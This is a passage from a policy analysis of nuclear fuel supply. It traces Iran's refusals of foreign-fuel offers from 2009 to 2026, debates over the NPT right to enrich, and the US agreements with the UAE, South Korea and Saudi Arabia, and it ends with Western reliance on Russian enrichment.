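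France, Russia and the United States accepted the draft within days, but Iran did not. It asked to exchange the uranium for finished fuel simultaneously and on its own territory. In December its foreign minister suggested starting with 400 kg on the Gulf island of Kish.

The fuel had not yet been made, so the two sides could not swap it for Iran's uranium immediately. The draft would have left Iran without its uranium or the fuel for about a year, and dependent on France, which Iran believed had already withheld uranium from it after Eurodif. Iran's version would have kept most of the LEU in Iran during that year, when the other governments most wanted it removed. ElBaradei suggested in November that Turkey hold the uranium in the meantime, which would have protected both sides, but Iran did not agree.

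Domestic politics also contributed to the refusal. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad defended the deal at first, but his rivals attacked it, including Mir-Hossein Mousavi, the reformist who had run against him that June and disputed the result. Distrust of the swap therefore extended beyond the government, though some critics may mainly have wanted to deny Ahmadinejad a success.

### What Brazil and Turkey negotiated

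On 17 May 2010 Iran signed the Tehran Declaration with Brazil and Turkey, both then members of the Security Council. In it, Iran accepted the Turkish arrangement it had not taken up in November 2009.

| Term | Vienna draft, October 2009 | Tehran Declaration, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| LEU leaving Iran | 1,200 kg, about three-quarters of the stock | 1,200 kg, about half of the stock |
| Destination | Russia, for further enrichment | Turkey, for storage, still as Iran's property |
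| When it would leave | By the end of 2009 | Within a month of a final agreement |
| Fuel for the reactor | About 120 kg, roughly a year later | 120 kg within a year |
| If the fuel did not come | Iran's uranium would already be in Russia | Turkey would return the LEU on request |
| Enrichment in Iran | Iran not required to stop | Affirmed as part of a right to the fuel cycle |
| Enrichment to 20% | Not yet begun | Under way since February, and not mentioned |

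The declaration resolved the dispute over which side had to trust the other. But by May Iran's stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, so the same shipment would remove only about half of it. Iran had also begun enriching to nearly 20%, and its officials said it would continue even if the fuel arrived. The United States, France and Russia raised both points in their reply to the IAEA, and doubted that anyone could make the fuel within a year.

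Washington also did not want to lose Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions over a deal it considered inadequate. It had just won that support, which it announced the day after the declaration. The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against them.

Brazil felt misled. In a letter of 20 April, later published in the Brazilian press, President Obama had told President Lula that moving 1,200 kg out of Iran would build confidence, and had recommended storing it in Turkey. He did not make it a condition that Iran stop enriching to 20%, but he said the United States would pursue sanctions in the meantime. Lula had some reason to think he had obtained what Obama asked for, though Obama could answer that removing that amount no longer achieved its purpose.

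### Iran makes the fuel itself

Iran started enriching to nearly 20% on 9 February 2010, saying that it had no other way to fuel the reactor. Many foreign specialists doubted that it could make the fuel assemblies, but in February 2012 it loaded its first domestically made fuel. Perkovich and Goldschmidt had warned in 2009 that supplying 19.75% fuel might strengthen Iran's case for enriching to that level, but the failure to supply it strengthened that case more.

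In September 2011 Ahmadinejad said that Iran would stop enriching uranium to 20% if it could buy the fuel. Other Iranian officials contradicted him, and nobody tested the offer. The amount Iran made suggests that fuel was no longer the only purpose. By January 2014, when an interim agreement halted 20% enrichment, Iran had produced nearly 450 kg of UF6 at that level, containing about 300 kg of uranium. That would fuel the Tehran reactor for more than 40 years. Iran said it planned more research reactors, but it had not built them.

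### The 2015 deal and its end

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, let Iran keep enriching uranium to 3.67% with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and import fuel for the Tehran reactor. That December, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. This exchange was much larger than the one Iran had refused in 2009, but Iran kept its enrichment plant and so could replace what it sent away.

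President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although Davenport notes that Iran was complying with it. In 2020 his administration also ended the sanctions waiver that let foreign companies supply enriched uranium for the Tehran reactor. The Biden administration restored the waiver two years later. Iran saw this as proof that an American president might not keep a predecessor's promises.

Russia's record suggests that Iran could rely on foreign fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), renewed sanctions had not prevented Iran from getting the fuel its operating reactors needed. A later Arms Control Association bulletin reported that Russia delivered more fuel for the Tehran reactor in May 2025. The United States had broken a promise to lift sanctions, not a promise to supply fuel. Iran's response also did little to reassure its critics. After 2019 it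 exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60%, a level for which it had no civilian need.

### Where would a shared plant stand?

When Iran and the United States resumed talks in April 2025, they considered a regional consortium in which Iran and its Arab neighbours would jointly own an enrichment plant. On 31 May the United States gave Iran a written proposal. Barak Ravid of Axios reported that it would have allowed limited, low-level enrichment in Iran for a period still to be agreed, though American officials were publicly demanding that Iran not enrich at all. The Arms Control Association adds that Iran would have phased out its own enrichment as the consortium began operating.

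The two sides still disagreed about where to put the consortium's enrichment plant. American negotiators wanted it outside Iran, and Iranian officials said they would consider a consortium only if it operated on Iranian soil. Reports mentioned a Gulf island as a compromise. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, ruled out any arrangement, including a consortium, that made Iran depend entirely on foreigners for fuel.

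The location of a shared plant mattered because the host country can take it over. If the plant were in an Arab country, Iran might have been denied enriched uranium, as it was with Eurodif. If the plant were in Iran and the partnership failed, Iran would have kept the centrifuges.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites on 21 June. Araghchi, the foreign minister, said afterwards that Iran had stopped enriching because of the damage but could not give up enrichment.

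The consortium proposal returned when talks resumed in February 2026. Israel Hayom (2026) reported that Iran proposed one in the first round to make fuel rods for civilian use. Iran Watch's *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* adds that Iran's version would have been based in Iran. However, Shahla's *US accepts Iran’s bid to maintain uranium enrichment, ISNA says* reports that an unnamed Iranian diplomat said no regional arrangement was under discussion.

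### Free fuel, on whose terms?

The two sides also gave conflicting accounts of what the United States was demanding that February. Araghchi said the United States had not asked for zero enrichment. A senior American official told Axios that Trump's position was zero enrichment, though the United States would study a proposal for "small, token enrichment" if Iran could prove it harmless (Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026)).

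Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, first described the fuel offer publicly in a Fox News interview with Sean Hannity on 2 March, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. JNS's *Iran boasted of being able to produce 11 nuclear bombs, Witkoff says* quotes him describing the offer as "10 years of no enrichment whatsoever, and we would pay for the fuel" and saying that Iran "flatly rejected" it. Axios, citing sources, had already reported an offer of free fuel for Iran's power plants in exchange for a ten-year halt to enrichment, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*.

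American accounts of the terms changed from day to day. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the call of 28 February, and Davenport's later analysis describes the briefing of 3 March.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and occasion | How long the fuel would be free | Iran's reply, as the Americans told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Unnamed US officials, press call | "Forever" | It needed enrichment |
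| 2 March | Witkoff, Fox News | Ten years | A flat rejection |
| 3 March | Witkoff, briefing | Not specified, for research reactors | "An assault on our dignity" |
| 10 March | Witkoff, Newsmax (2026) | "At least 10 years, perhaps longer" | "We don't need you to do that for us" |

These differences matter to a buyer because ten years of free fuel would cover only a small part of a power reactor's life, and fuel for research reactors alone would be of no use at Bushehr. According to Iran Watch, American negotiators were also insisting that a deal have no expiry date. If the ban on enrichment was permanent and the free fuel was not, Iran would eventually have had to buy all its fuel.

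Iran's quoted replies come from Witkoff, who was explaining why the talks had failed. On 26 February, the last day of talks, Iranian state television said Iran would continue enriching, would not send its uranium abroad and wanted sanctions lifted, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). This supports Witkoff's claim that Iran refused to stop enriching, but doesn't confirm his account of why.

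The proposal Iran brought that day would have paused enrichment for several years. Officials who described it to Davenport's association said Iran would then have enriched to as much as 20% for the Tehran reactor and others it planned, using up to 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges. It would not have accumulated enriched gas. Davenport thought the proposal was too permissive to be an effective barrier to a weapon, but also saw it as an opening bid that showed some flexibility. Infobae's *El régimen iraní aceptó no almacenar uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported that Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, told CBS that Iran could not build a bomb without a stockpile. Trump told reporters that he would accept no enrichment at all.

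Witkoff concluded from Iran's refusal that it wanted enrichment "for the purpose of weaponizing" (CBS News, *Trump envoy Steve Witkoff says Iran claimed it had enough enriched uranium*). He also cited the seven or eight years' supply of fuel at the Tehran reactor as evidence of secret stockpiling. Davenport replies that the IAEA had been publishing the amount, 45.5 kg in May 2025, and that the uranium was in finished fuel assemblies. Iran would have had to convert it back into gas before enriching it further, and Israel had destroyed the plant that could do this. Iran also had good reason to store several years' fuel, because it had twice nearly run out of willing suppliers for the reactor.

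It is also unclear how the United States would have delivered the fuel. American-made fuel would have required a 123 agreement, which Congress could have blocked, and, as at Tarapur, export licences. Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised these obstacles or offered any assurance against interruption. The omission was serious because the United States had bombed Iran the previous June, during negotiations.

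### The talks after the war began

The strikes that began on 28 February killed Khamenei, but his successors did not abandon enrichment. After a ceasefire on 8 April, the United States and Iran met in Islamabad. The United States asked for a 20-year moratorium on enrichment, and Iran offered a period in single digits, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). Iran's figure was five years. By early May, three sources had told Axios that the moratorium would last at least 12 years, and one thought 15 likely (*U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war*, 2026).

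Free fuel played little part in this bargaining. Axios' *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving Iran $20 billion for its enriched uranium, many times the cost of ten years of reactor fuel. The draft under discussion also called the moratorium "voluntary", so Iran could pause enrichment without conceding that anyone could force it to.

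The memorandum that followed in June required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). The parties signed it on 18 June and gave themselves until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). They failed, and the memorandum soon broke down over a dispute about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

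On 27 September, during the UN General Assembly, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said that the United States had offered in earlier negotiations to sell Iran uranium for a civilian programme (Dominican Republic Post's *Mike Waltz* (2026)). Trump had just rejected Iran's latest proposal, according to Ravid (2026), in *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*. He then denied having offered sanctions relief or frozen funds, insisting "I offered them NOTHING!" (Israel National News' *Trump rejects Axios report* (2026)).

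On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium on its own territory to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal. Its unnamed sources attributed the plan to Pakistan and Qatar (Weiss (2026), *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). Neither government has confirmed it. Six days later Iran's foreign ministry said that it had held no nuclear talks lately and did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026)). On 21 November, according to the Russian magazine Profil, Al Arabiya reported that Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would not resume enriching. The two Al Arabiya reports are hard to reconcile unless the American position changed in between or the first report was wrong.

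As of early December 2026, Iran and the United States have not reached an agreement. On 1 December a Qatari official was still describing efforts to revive the talks (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran wants the United States to lift its naval blockade and release frozen money before nuclear negotiations begin. On 4 December President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was still willing to talk, although it had been attacked three times during earlier negotiations (Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*).

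### Fear of cutoff, a weapons option or sovereignty?

Iran's refusal alone did not justify Witkoff's inference about its motives. A government that feared a supply cutoff would have turned down his fuel offer, and so would one that wanted a weapons option or objected on principle to giving up enrichment. Iran's counter-offers and what it did with its centrifuges are better evidence.

Iran's refusal in 2009 fits well with a fear of being cut off. The reactor was running short of fuel, its original supplier had abandoned it, and Iran objected specifically to giving up its uranium before it received the fuel. By 2025, Iran's fuel needs gave it much less reason for that fear. The Arms Control Association judged that Iran had almost no need for domestically enriched uranium, because Russia supplied fuel for its operating reactors. Iran could point to planned reactors that Russia had not contracted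 to fuel, such as a power reactor of its own design at Darkhovin, but they would not need fuel for years. A buyer worried only about supply might also have asked Witkoff for a larger reserve of finished fuel or a second supplier, but Iran asked to keep its centrifuges.

There is stronger evidence than the refusal that Iran wanted the option of building a weapon. It ran an organised weapons programme until 2003 and hid its early enrichment from inspectors. In June 2025 it held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's figures, and none of its reactors used such material. But Iran may have wanted the option without having decided to build a bomb. American intelligence assessed in 2025 that it was not building one, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that his inspectors saw no structured weapons programme. Iran's offer to keep no stock of enriched gas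 would have made a bomb slower to build, though 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges would have preserved much of the capability.

Some of Iran's smaller offers make little sense as either fuel supply or weapons work. In 2005 it proposed limiting itself to 164 centrifuges. Each would do roughly one SWU a year, so together they could do about a thousandth of the enrichment a large power reactor needs, and would take some 35 years to produce one significant quantity of weapons uranium. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported a plan under which Iran would enrich only to 1.5% after a suspension of three to five years, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Neither Bushehr nor the Tehran reactor can use uranium enriched to that level. Such offers look like attempts to preserve the principle of enriching at home, which would fit Khamenei's statement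 in June 2025 that the American approach contradicted Iran's belief in self-reliance. But the offers do not rule out a weapons option, because the work could also have kept engineers in practice for a larger programme later.

The Arms Control Association suggests that Iran also wanted a way to respond if the United States abandoned another agreement and reimposed sanctions. A guarantee of free fuel would have protected its reactors against a fuel shortage, but left Iran with less leverage to keep sanctions lifted.

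This also helps explain why Iran could offer a five-year pause in enrichment while refusing ten years of free fuel. After the pause, it could still have claimed the right to enrich. In 2015, when the powers let it keep a small plant, Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and bought its reactor fuel from abroad.

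## Is there a right to enrich, and can a state be asked to give it up?

Iran and other NPT members without nuclear weapons base their claim to a right to enrich uranium on Article IV of the treaty. The United States says the article contains no such right. Speeches about the dispute overstate its practical importance, because a state can promise not to enrich even if it has the right to. The United States has asked several buyers of nuclear technology for that promise, but has recently become less insistent.

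### What Article IV covers

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to exercise their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II bars all other parties from acquiring them. None of the three articles mentions enrichment.

Those who see a right to enrich start from the fact that the treaty does not mention enrichment. A state may generally do what no rule of international law forbids, and the treaty's ban covers nuclear weapons. Article III also requires inspections of all peaceful nuclear material, and the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s lists enrichment plants among the facilities it covers, which would be odd if members could not lawfully own them. In 1968 William Foster, who led the American arms control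 agency during the negotiations, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. Later practice fits his view. When Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in 2025 that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that enriched, the Arms Control Association pointed out that Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands did too.

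The United States argues that the treaty's silence on enrichment creates no right to it. The words "in conformity with" also limit whatever right exists, since Article IV does not cover a state that enriches in order to build a bomb. But the same centrifuges can serve either purpose, so applying this condition depends on intentions that outsiders have to infer. When the treaty's members restated the right in 1995, they added conformity with Article III, which gave more weight to a state's record with inspectors. They did not settle whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement loses the right, or for how long. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told a House committee that Iran could one day "have such a right" under inspection, after it had met other countries' concerns. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the view that no right exists.

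At the 2000 and 2010 review conferences, the treaty's members, including the United States, moved somewhat towards the recipients' position by agreeing to respect each country's choices about peaceful nuclear energy and its "fuel-cycle policies". Lawyers take agreements among a treaty's parties into account when interpreting it, but these agreements did not mention enrichment or any duty to assist it.

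On balance, the treaty seems to permit enrichment that is peaceful and under safeguards. But binding decisions of the UN Security Council override rights under other treaties, and in 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The word "inalienable" also does not stop a government from agreeing not to use the right, as Iran partly did when it accepted limits in 2015.

### Being allowed to enrich and being sold the means

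Some recipients read Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" as a duty to sell them enrichment technology. The case for this is much weaker than the case for letting them enrich. "Possible" leaves the exporter some judgment, Article I gives the nuclear-weapon states a reason for caution, and the negotiators of the 1960s did not accept proposals for an explicit duty to share all fuel-making technology. A state can therefore be free to build a centrifuge plant even though no one is obliged to sell it one, as was the case for Brazil in the 1970s.

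For decades, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, told exporters only to show restraint with enrichment and reprocessing technology, but in 2011 it set out conditions. According to Kelsey Davenport's analysis for the Arms Control Association (2026), a recipient should have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force. Until it does, it should implement "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the agency's Board. That exception suits Argentina and Brazil, which have such an arrangement, ABACC, but not the protocol. The guidelines also encourage exporters to supply enrichment plants as black boxes, as Germany had proposed in 2007.

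These rules gave recipients published criteria in place of a supplier's unexplained discretion. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and suppliers can still refuse a state that meets every criterion, since the group continues to discourage such sales.

### The promise Abu Dhabi made

In 2008 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would do without enrichment and reprocessing and rely on long-term contracts with foreign suppliers. Squassoni writes that the UAE's reasons were mainly economic, though it also recognised foreign concern about such plants in developing countries. Its 2009 agreement with the United States made the policy legally binding, so the UAE may not have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, even if it builds them without American help. Ordinary American agreements only require a partner to get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material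 covered by the agreement.

In return for giving up enrichment, the UAE got access to American nuclear exports. This mattered even though it bought its four reactors from South Korea, because their design included American technology. Washington did not guarantee its fuel supply, and in 2012 the UAE signed fuel contracts with six companies, including Urenco, France's Areva and Russia's Tenex. It could therefore buy from several enrichers, a protection that India's 1963 agreement had ruled out for Tarapur.

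The UAE also secured a minute to the agreement in which the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own agreement. This protection is limited because the United States only has to consult, and the UAE remains bound by its promise unless both governments agree to a change.

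American officials and legislators began to call these terms the gold standard. Some mean only the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, while others include the Additional Protocol, which the UAE also accepted.

### Who else had to promise

Few other states followed. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Menton (2026) counts 26 American cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard. Taiwan is a special case because it depends on the United States for its security, and Washington forced it to end secret weapons work in the 1980s.

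The United States did not require Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Their agreement records Vietnam's intention to buy fuel on the international market, and Congress let it take effect in 2014 despite some complaints. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States demanded a legally binding promise from Jordan and Saudi Arabia because it worried more about proliferation in the Middle East. Talks with both countries stalled.

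Japan has had the most generous terms of any state without nuclear weapons. After the dispute over the Tokai plant, Japan and the United States negotiated a new agreement in 1987. In it, the United States consented in advance to the reprocessing of American-origin fuel in Japan's civilian programme, so Japan no longer has to ask each time. Japan also runs its own enrichment plant.

### South Korea's wait for consent

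South Korea has often compared itself with Japan. It gave up its 1970s contract for a French reprocessing plant after what Squassoni calls intense diplomatic lobbying by the United States. In 1992 the two Koreas jointly renounced enrichment and reprocessing, but the North later built enrichment plants.

When its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States neared its end in 2014, South Korea wanted advance consent like Japan's. The two governments could not agree, so they extended the old agreement for two years. A new agreement, signed in 2015, lets South Korea enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20% if a high-level commission of the two countries approves, but for ten years the United States opposed the use of this procedure.

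President Trump reversed that position in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet, the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean civil enrichment and reprocessing, within the existing agreement and American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and promised to work on finding fuel for them. Neither statement gave South Korea consent to enrich. The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026) notes that South Korea still needs American permission, and Davenport's analysis says the United States will not transfer enrichment technology.

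The follow-up talks opened in June 2026. The governments planned a second round for July but had set no date by October, even though their presidents had agreed in September to move faster. On 30 October a senior South Korean official said that the talks were on hold, according to *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. That week an American official said in Seoul that he saw room for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but that "there are a lot of issues" to work through (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*).

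South Korea's bargaining position has improved for reasons unrelated to safeguards. It has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs, and its vice foreign minister told legislators that investment and security were "closely linked". The United States also needs Korean companies to build reactors, and a US official called their participation in nuclear expansion "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026).

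### What Saudi Arabia obtained

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement for more than a decade. Riyadh refused two American conditions, that it renounce enrichment and that it accept the Additional Protocol. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, a briefing by the American advocacy group J Street, describes Riyadh as insisting on the full enrichment rights of an NPT member. The two governments declared the negotiations complete in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced the signing on 22 July. The Trump administration had dropped both conditions. Marco Rubio, who now defends the agreement, co-sponsored a bill as a senator that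 would have required them.

The 30-year agreement sets out a route to enrichment:

1. The two countries carry out a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion.
2. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%.
3. After a further study, they may raise the limit to 20%.

The United States does not have to supply a plant, and would withhold centrifuge designs even if it did. Press reports describe a possible American-built "black box" plant. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study's conclusion was against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. Two classified side letters may contain these terms. Trump has said there will be no enrichment, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, sees no near-term reason for it in a country without a reactor.

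A separate safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit sites of American-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. They would apparently have no right to look for undeclared work elsewhere, which the protocol is mainly meant to allow. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. Davenport thinks they guard against diversion from known plants much better than against a secret programme. She also considers the agreement at odds with the suppliers' 2011 rules. Washington might answer that the new arrangement is an "appropriate" agreement with the IAEA, but the public assessment it sent to Congress does not discuss the rules.

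The commercial terms matter as much to a buyer worried about supply. Saudi Arabia agrees to use "qualified suppliers" for reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. The two governments could add foreign companies to the list, but the clause plainly favours American ones, and one side letter reportedly deals with exclusivity. If Saudi Arabia has promised to buy mainly from the United States, it has given up some of the choice of suppliers that protects the UAE. American enrichers already struggle to meet demand at home.

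The day after the announcement, Trump added another condition, writing that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such term. Supply assurances were supposed to remove this kind of political risk, in which a supplier makes a new demand after signature that is unrelated to proliferation.

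Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, according to the date on the transmittal letter. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, gives the date as 24 July. On 15 October two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Krakoff 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). The 90-day review began on 14 September and ends on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), or on 14 December, according to *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

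As of early December the Senate had not voted. Aides expected a close result, but opponents would need majorities in both houses and then two-thirds of each to override a veto. If opponents fail, the agreement can enter into force once the governments exchange diplomatic letters. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so the new Congress may try to restrict exports under the agreement after it convenes in January.

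### Does unequal treatment breed distrust?

| Partner | American terms on enrichment | Additional Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No renunciation; runs its own plant | Yes |
| UAE | Binding ban | Yes |
| Vietnam | Stated intention to buy fuel, no binding ban | Yes |
| South Korea | Possible below 20%, with joint approval | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Possible to 5%, later 20%, after joint studies and approval | No |

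Recipients have reason to find this list arbitrary. Iran objects to limits that other NPT members do not face, South Korea wants the same terms as Japan, and the UAE thought unequal treatment likely enough to negotiate a clause against it. India has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, and in 2008 Squassoni foresaw that giving it consent to reprocess would raise the question of why South Korea could not have the same.

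Resentment of unequal terms is different from fear that fuel will not arrive. The UAE accepted stricter terms than almost any other state and still chose to depend on imported fuel. Unequal terms seem to have led states to refuse to formally renounce enrichment more often than to doubt their suppliers. They can also raise doubts about supply indirectly, because a buyer sees that its terms depend on its standing in Washington, which may change.

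Defenders of tailored terms reply that applying the same rules to unequal risks would make little sense. Japan had a large nuclear industry and a long record of inspections when it got its standing consent. An enrichment plant in the Gulf could alarm neighbours in a way that one in Vietnam might not. Menton also considers the gold standard a misleading benchmark, since nearly all American agreements fall short of it.

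The Saudi agreement weakens this defence. If the terms depended on risk, Saudi Arabia should have faced stricter ones than the UAE. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would seek a bomb if Iran built one, and it kept outdated, minimal inspection arrangements until 2024. Its civilian need for enrichment is still hypothetical, whereas South Korea already runs more than two dozen reactors. The separative work formula implies that a plant big enough to fuel the two 1,400-megawatt reactors Saudi Arabia plans could instead make enough material for over sixty weapons a year.

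Saudi Arabia had leverage because it could buy elsewhere. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the kingdom has long warned it might turn to China or Russia. Rubio says the agreement keeps those rivals out. An American role may well be safer than none, though neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in exporting enrichment, and Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. Other buyers could still conclude that holding out works.

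### Do voluntary renunciations last longer?

The UAE's policy of forgoing enrichment has lasted since 2008, longer than many promises made under pressure. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 at the urging of three European governments and had resumed by early 2006, maintaining throughout that the suspension was voluntary. But South Africa closed its enrichment plant by choice and was considering a new one less than two decades later. South Korea's 1992 declaration renouncing enrichment was formally voluntary, but the United States strongly encouraged it, and it depended on North Korea doing the same. Taiwan's renunciation owed much to American pressure and has held.

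These cases are too few and too different to support a rule. A state's reasons for renouncing enrichment seem to matter more than whether it was asked to. The UAE's economic reason still applies, since four reactors are too few to justify an enrichment plant. Taiwan still needs American protection. South Korea's promise lost much of its purpose when North Korea broke the bargain, although the South has not yet built an enrichment plant. Vietnam and Jordan made no binding promise and have not built one either, so the lack of a renunciation is poor evidence that a state intends to enrich.

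Demanding that a state give up enrichment can also give it a reason to keep an option it might never have used. Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment when neither had a power reactor. The UAE had already chosen to forgo it before the United States wrote that commitment into a treaty, which probably made the obligation easier to defend at home. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE could ask for the same route to enrichment, even if it has no more use for a plant than it had in 2008.

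## Can buyers of Russian fuel change supplier?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, utilities in the United States and the European Union were buying roughly a quarter or more of their enrichment from Russia. Their governments, which had advised other countries for decades to rely on the market, now wanted to stop relying on its largest seller. Almost five years later, utilities in both still buy from Russia. Any utility can replace Russian enrichment gradually by drawing on stocks and ordering from other enrichers as they add capacity. Owners of Russian-designed reactors also need fuel assemblies from another manufacturer, which can take much longer to arrange.

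### How large Russia's share is

The US Energy Department puts Russia's share of world enrichment capacity at 44%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The International Energy Agency puts it at 40%, with Urenco at 33%, China's state company at 15% and Orano at 12%, according to The Indian Express' *Doublespeak in US sanctions law*. Russia's plants can do more than 27 million separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to fuel nearly two hundred large reactors.

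American utilities bought 3.28 million SWU of Russian enrichment in 2025, or 26% of their total, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). In 2021 they bought 3.95 million, or 28%. The share fell to 20% in 2024 and then rose, partly because the utilities bought less enrichment overall.

Russia's share of EU purchases has fallen further. It was 37.9% in 2023, when owners of Russian-designed reactors were stockpiling fuel until regulators licensed alternatives, according to vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. It was 23.6% in 2024 and 22.6% in 2025, according to Euratom Supply Agency figures in S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026). The quantity bought from Russia grew in 2025, from 2.45 to 2.74 million SWU, but EU utilities increased their purchases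 from European plants much faster.

EU imports of Russian enriched uranium rose to €163.5 million in the first four months of 2026, from €20.7 million a year earlier. April alone accounted for more than half of the four-month total, and most of April's deliveries went to France. Nuclear fuel is shipped in a few large consignments, so four months' figures show little about the trend, though Russian state media presented them as proof that Europe could not manage without Russia.

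### Why sanctions left nuclear fuel out

A ban on Russian nuclear fuel could be very expensive for some buyers, while Russia would lose little revenue. EU countries paid Russia €22 billion for energy in 2024, of which only about €700 million was for nuclear fuel, according to the Ukrainian news site Lenta.UA, citing the Financial Times. EU sanctions also need every member's consent, and Hungary and Slovakia were the most opposed.

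Many utilities had long contracts they could not easily leave, according to *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, a July 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Certifying another manufacturer's fuel takes years, and low Russian prices had weakened competitors. The commentary still calls for sanctions on all of Rosatom, because its subsidiaries also make weapons for the war in Ukraine. Some of the commentary's evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, but Rosatom's own chief executive has described a growing volume of non-nuclear defence orders.

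*Russia continues to export uranium to the United States* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, finds that Moscow had not used uranium deliveries as a political weapon since 2022, even against hostile countries. Moscow wanted to protect Rosatom's reputation as a reliable supplier, which helps the company sell reactors elsewhere. Because Western buyers chose to leave a supplier that was still delivering, the episode tested the market less severely than a sudden embargo would have.

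### The American ban and its exceptions

The Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act, which President Biden signed in May 2024, banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium from 11 August that year until 2040. But the Secretary of Energy can waive the ban until 1 January 2028 if a reactor or an American nuclear company has no other viable source, or if the import is in the national interest, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Russian Uranium Ban Waiver Guidance*.

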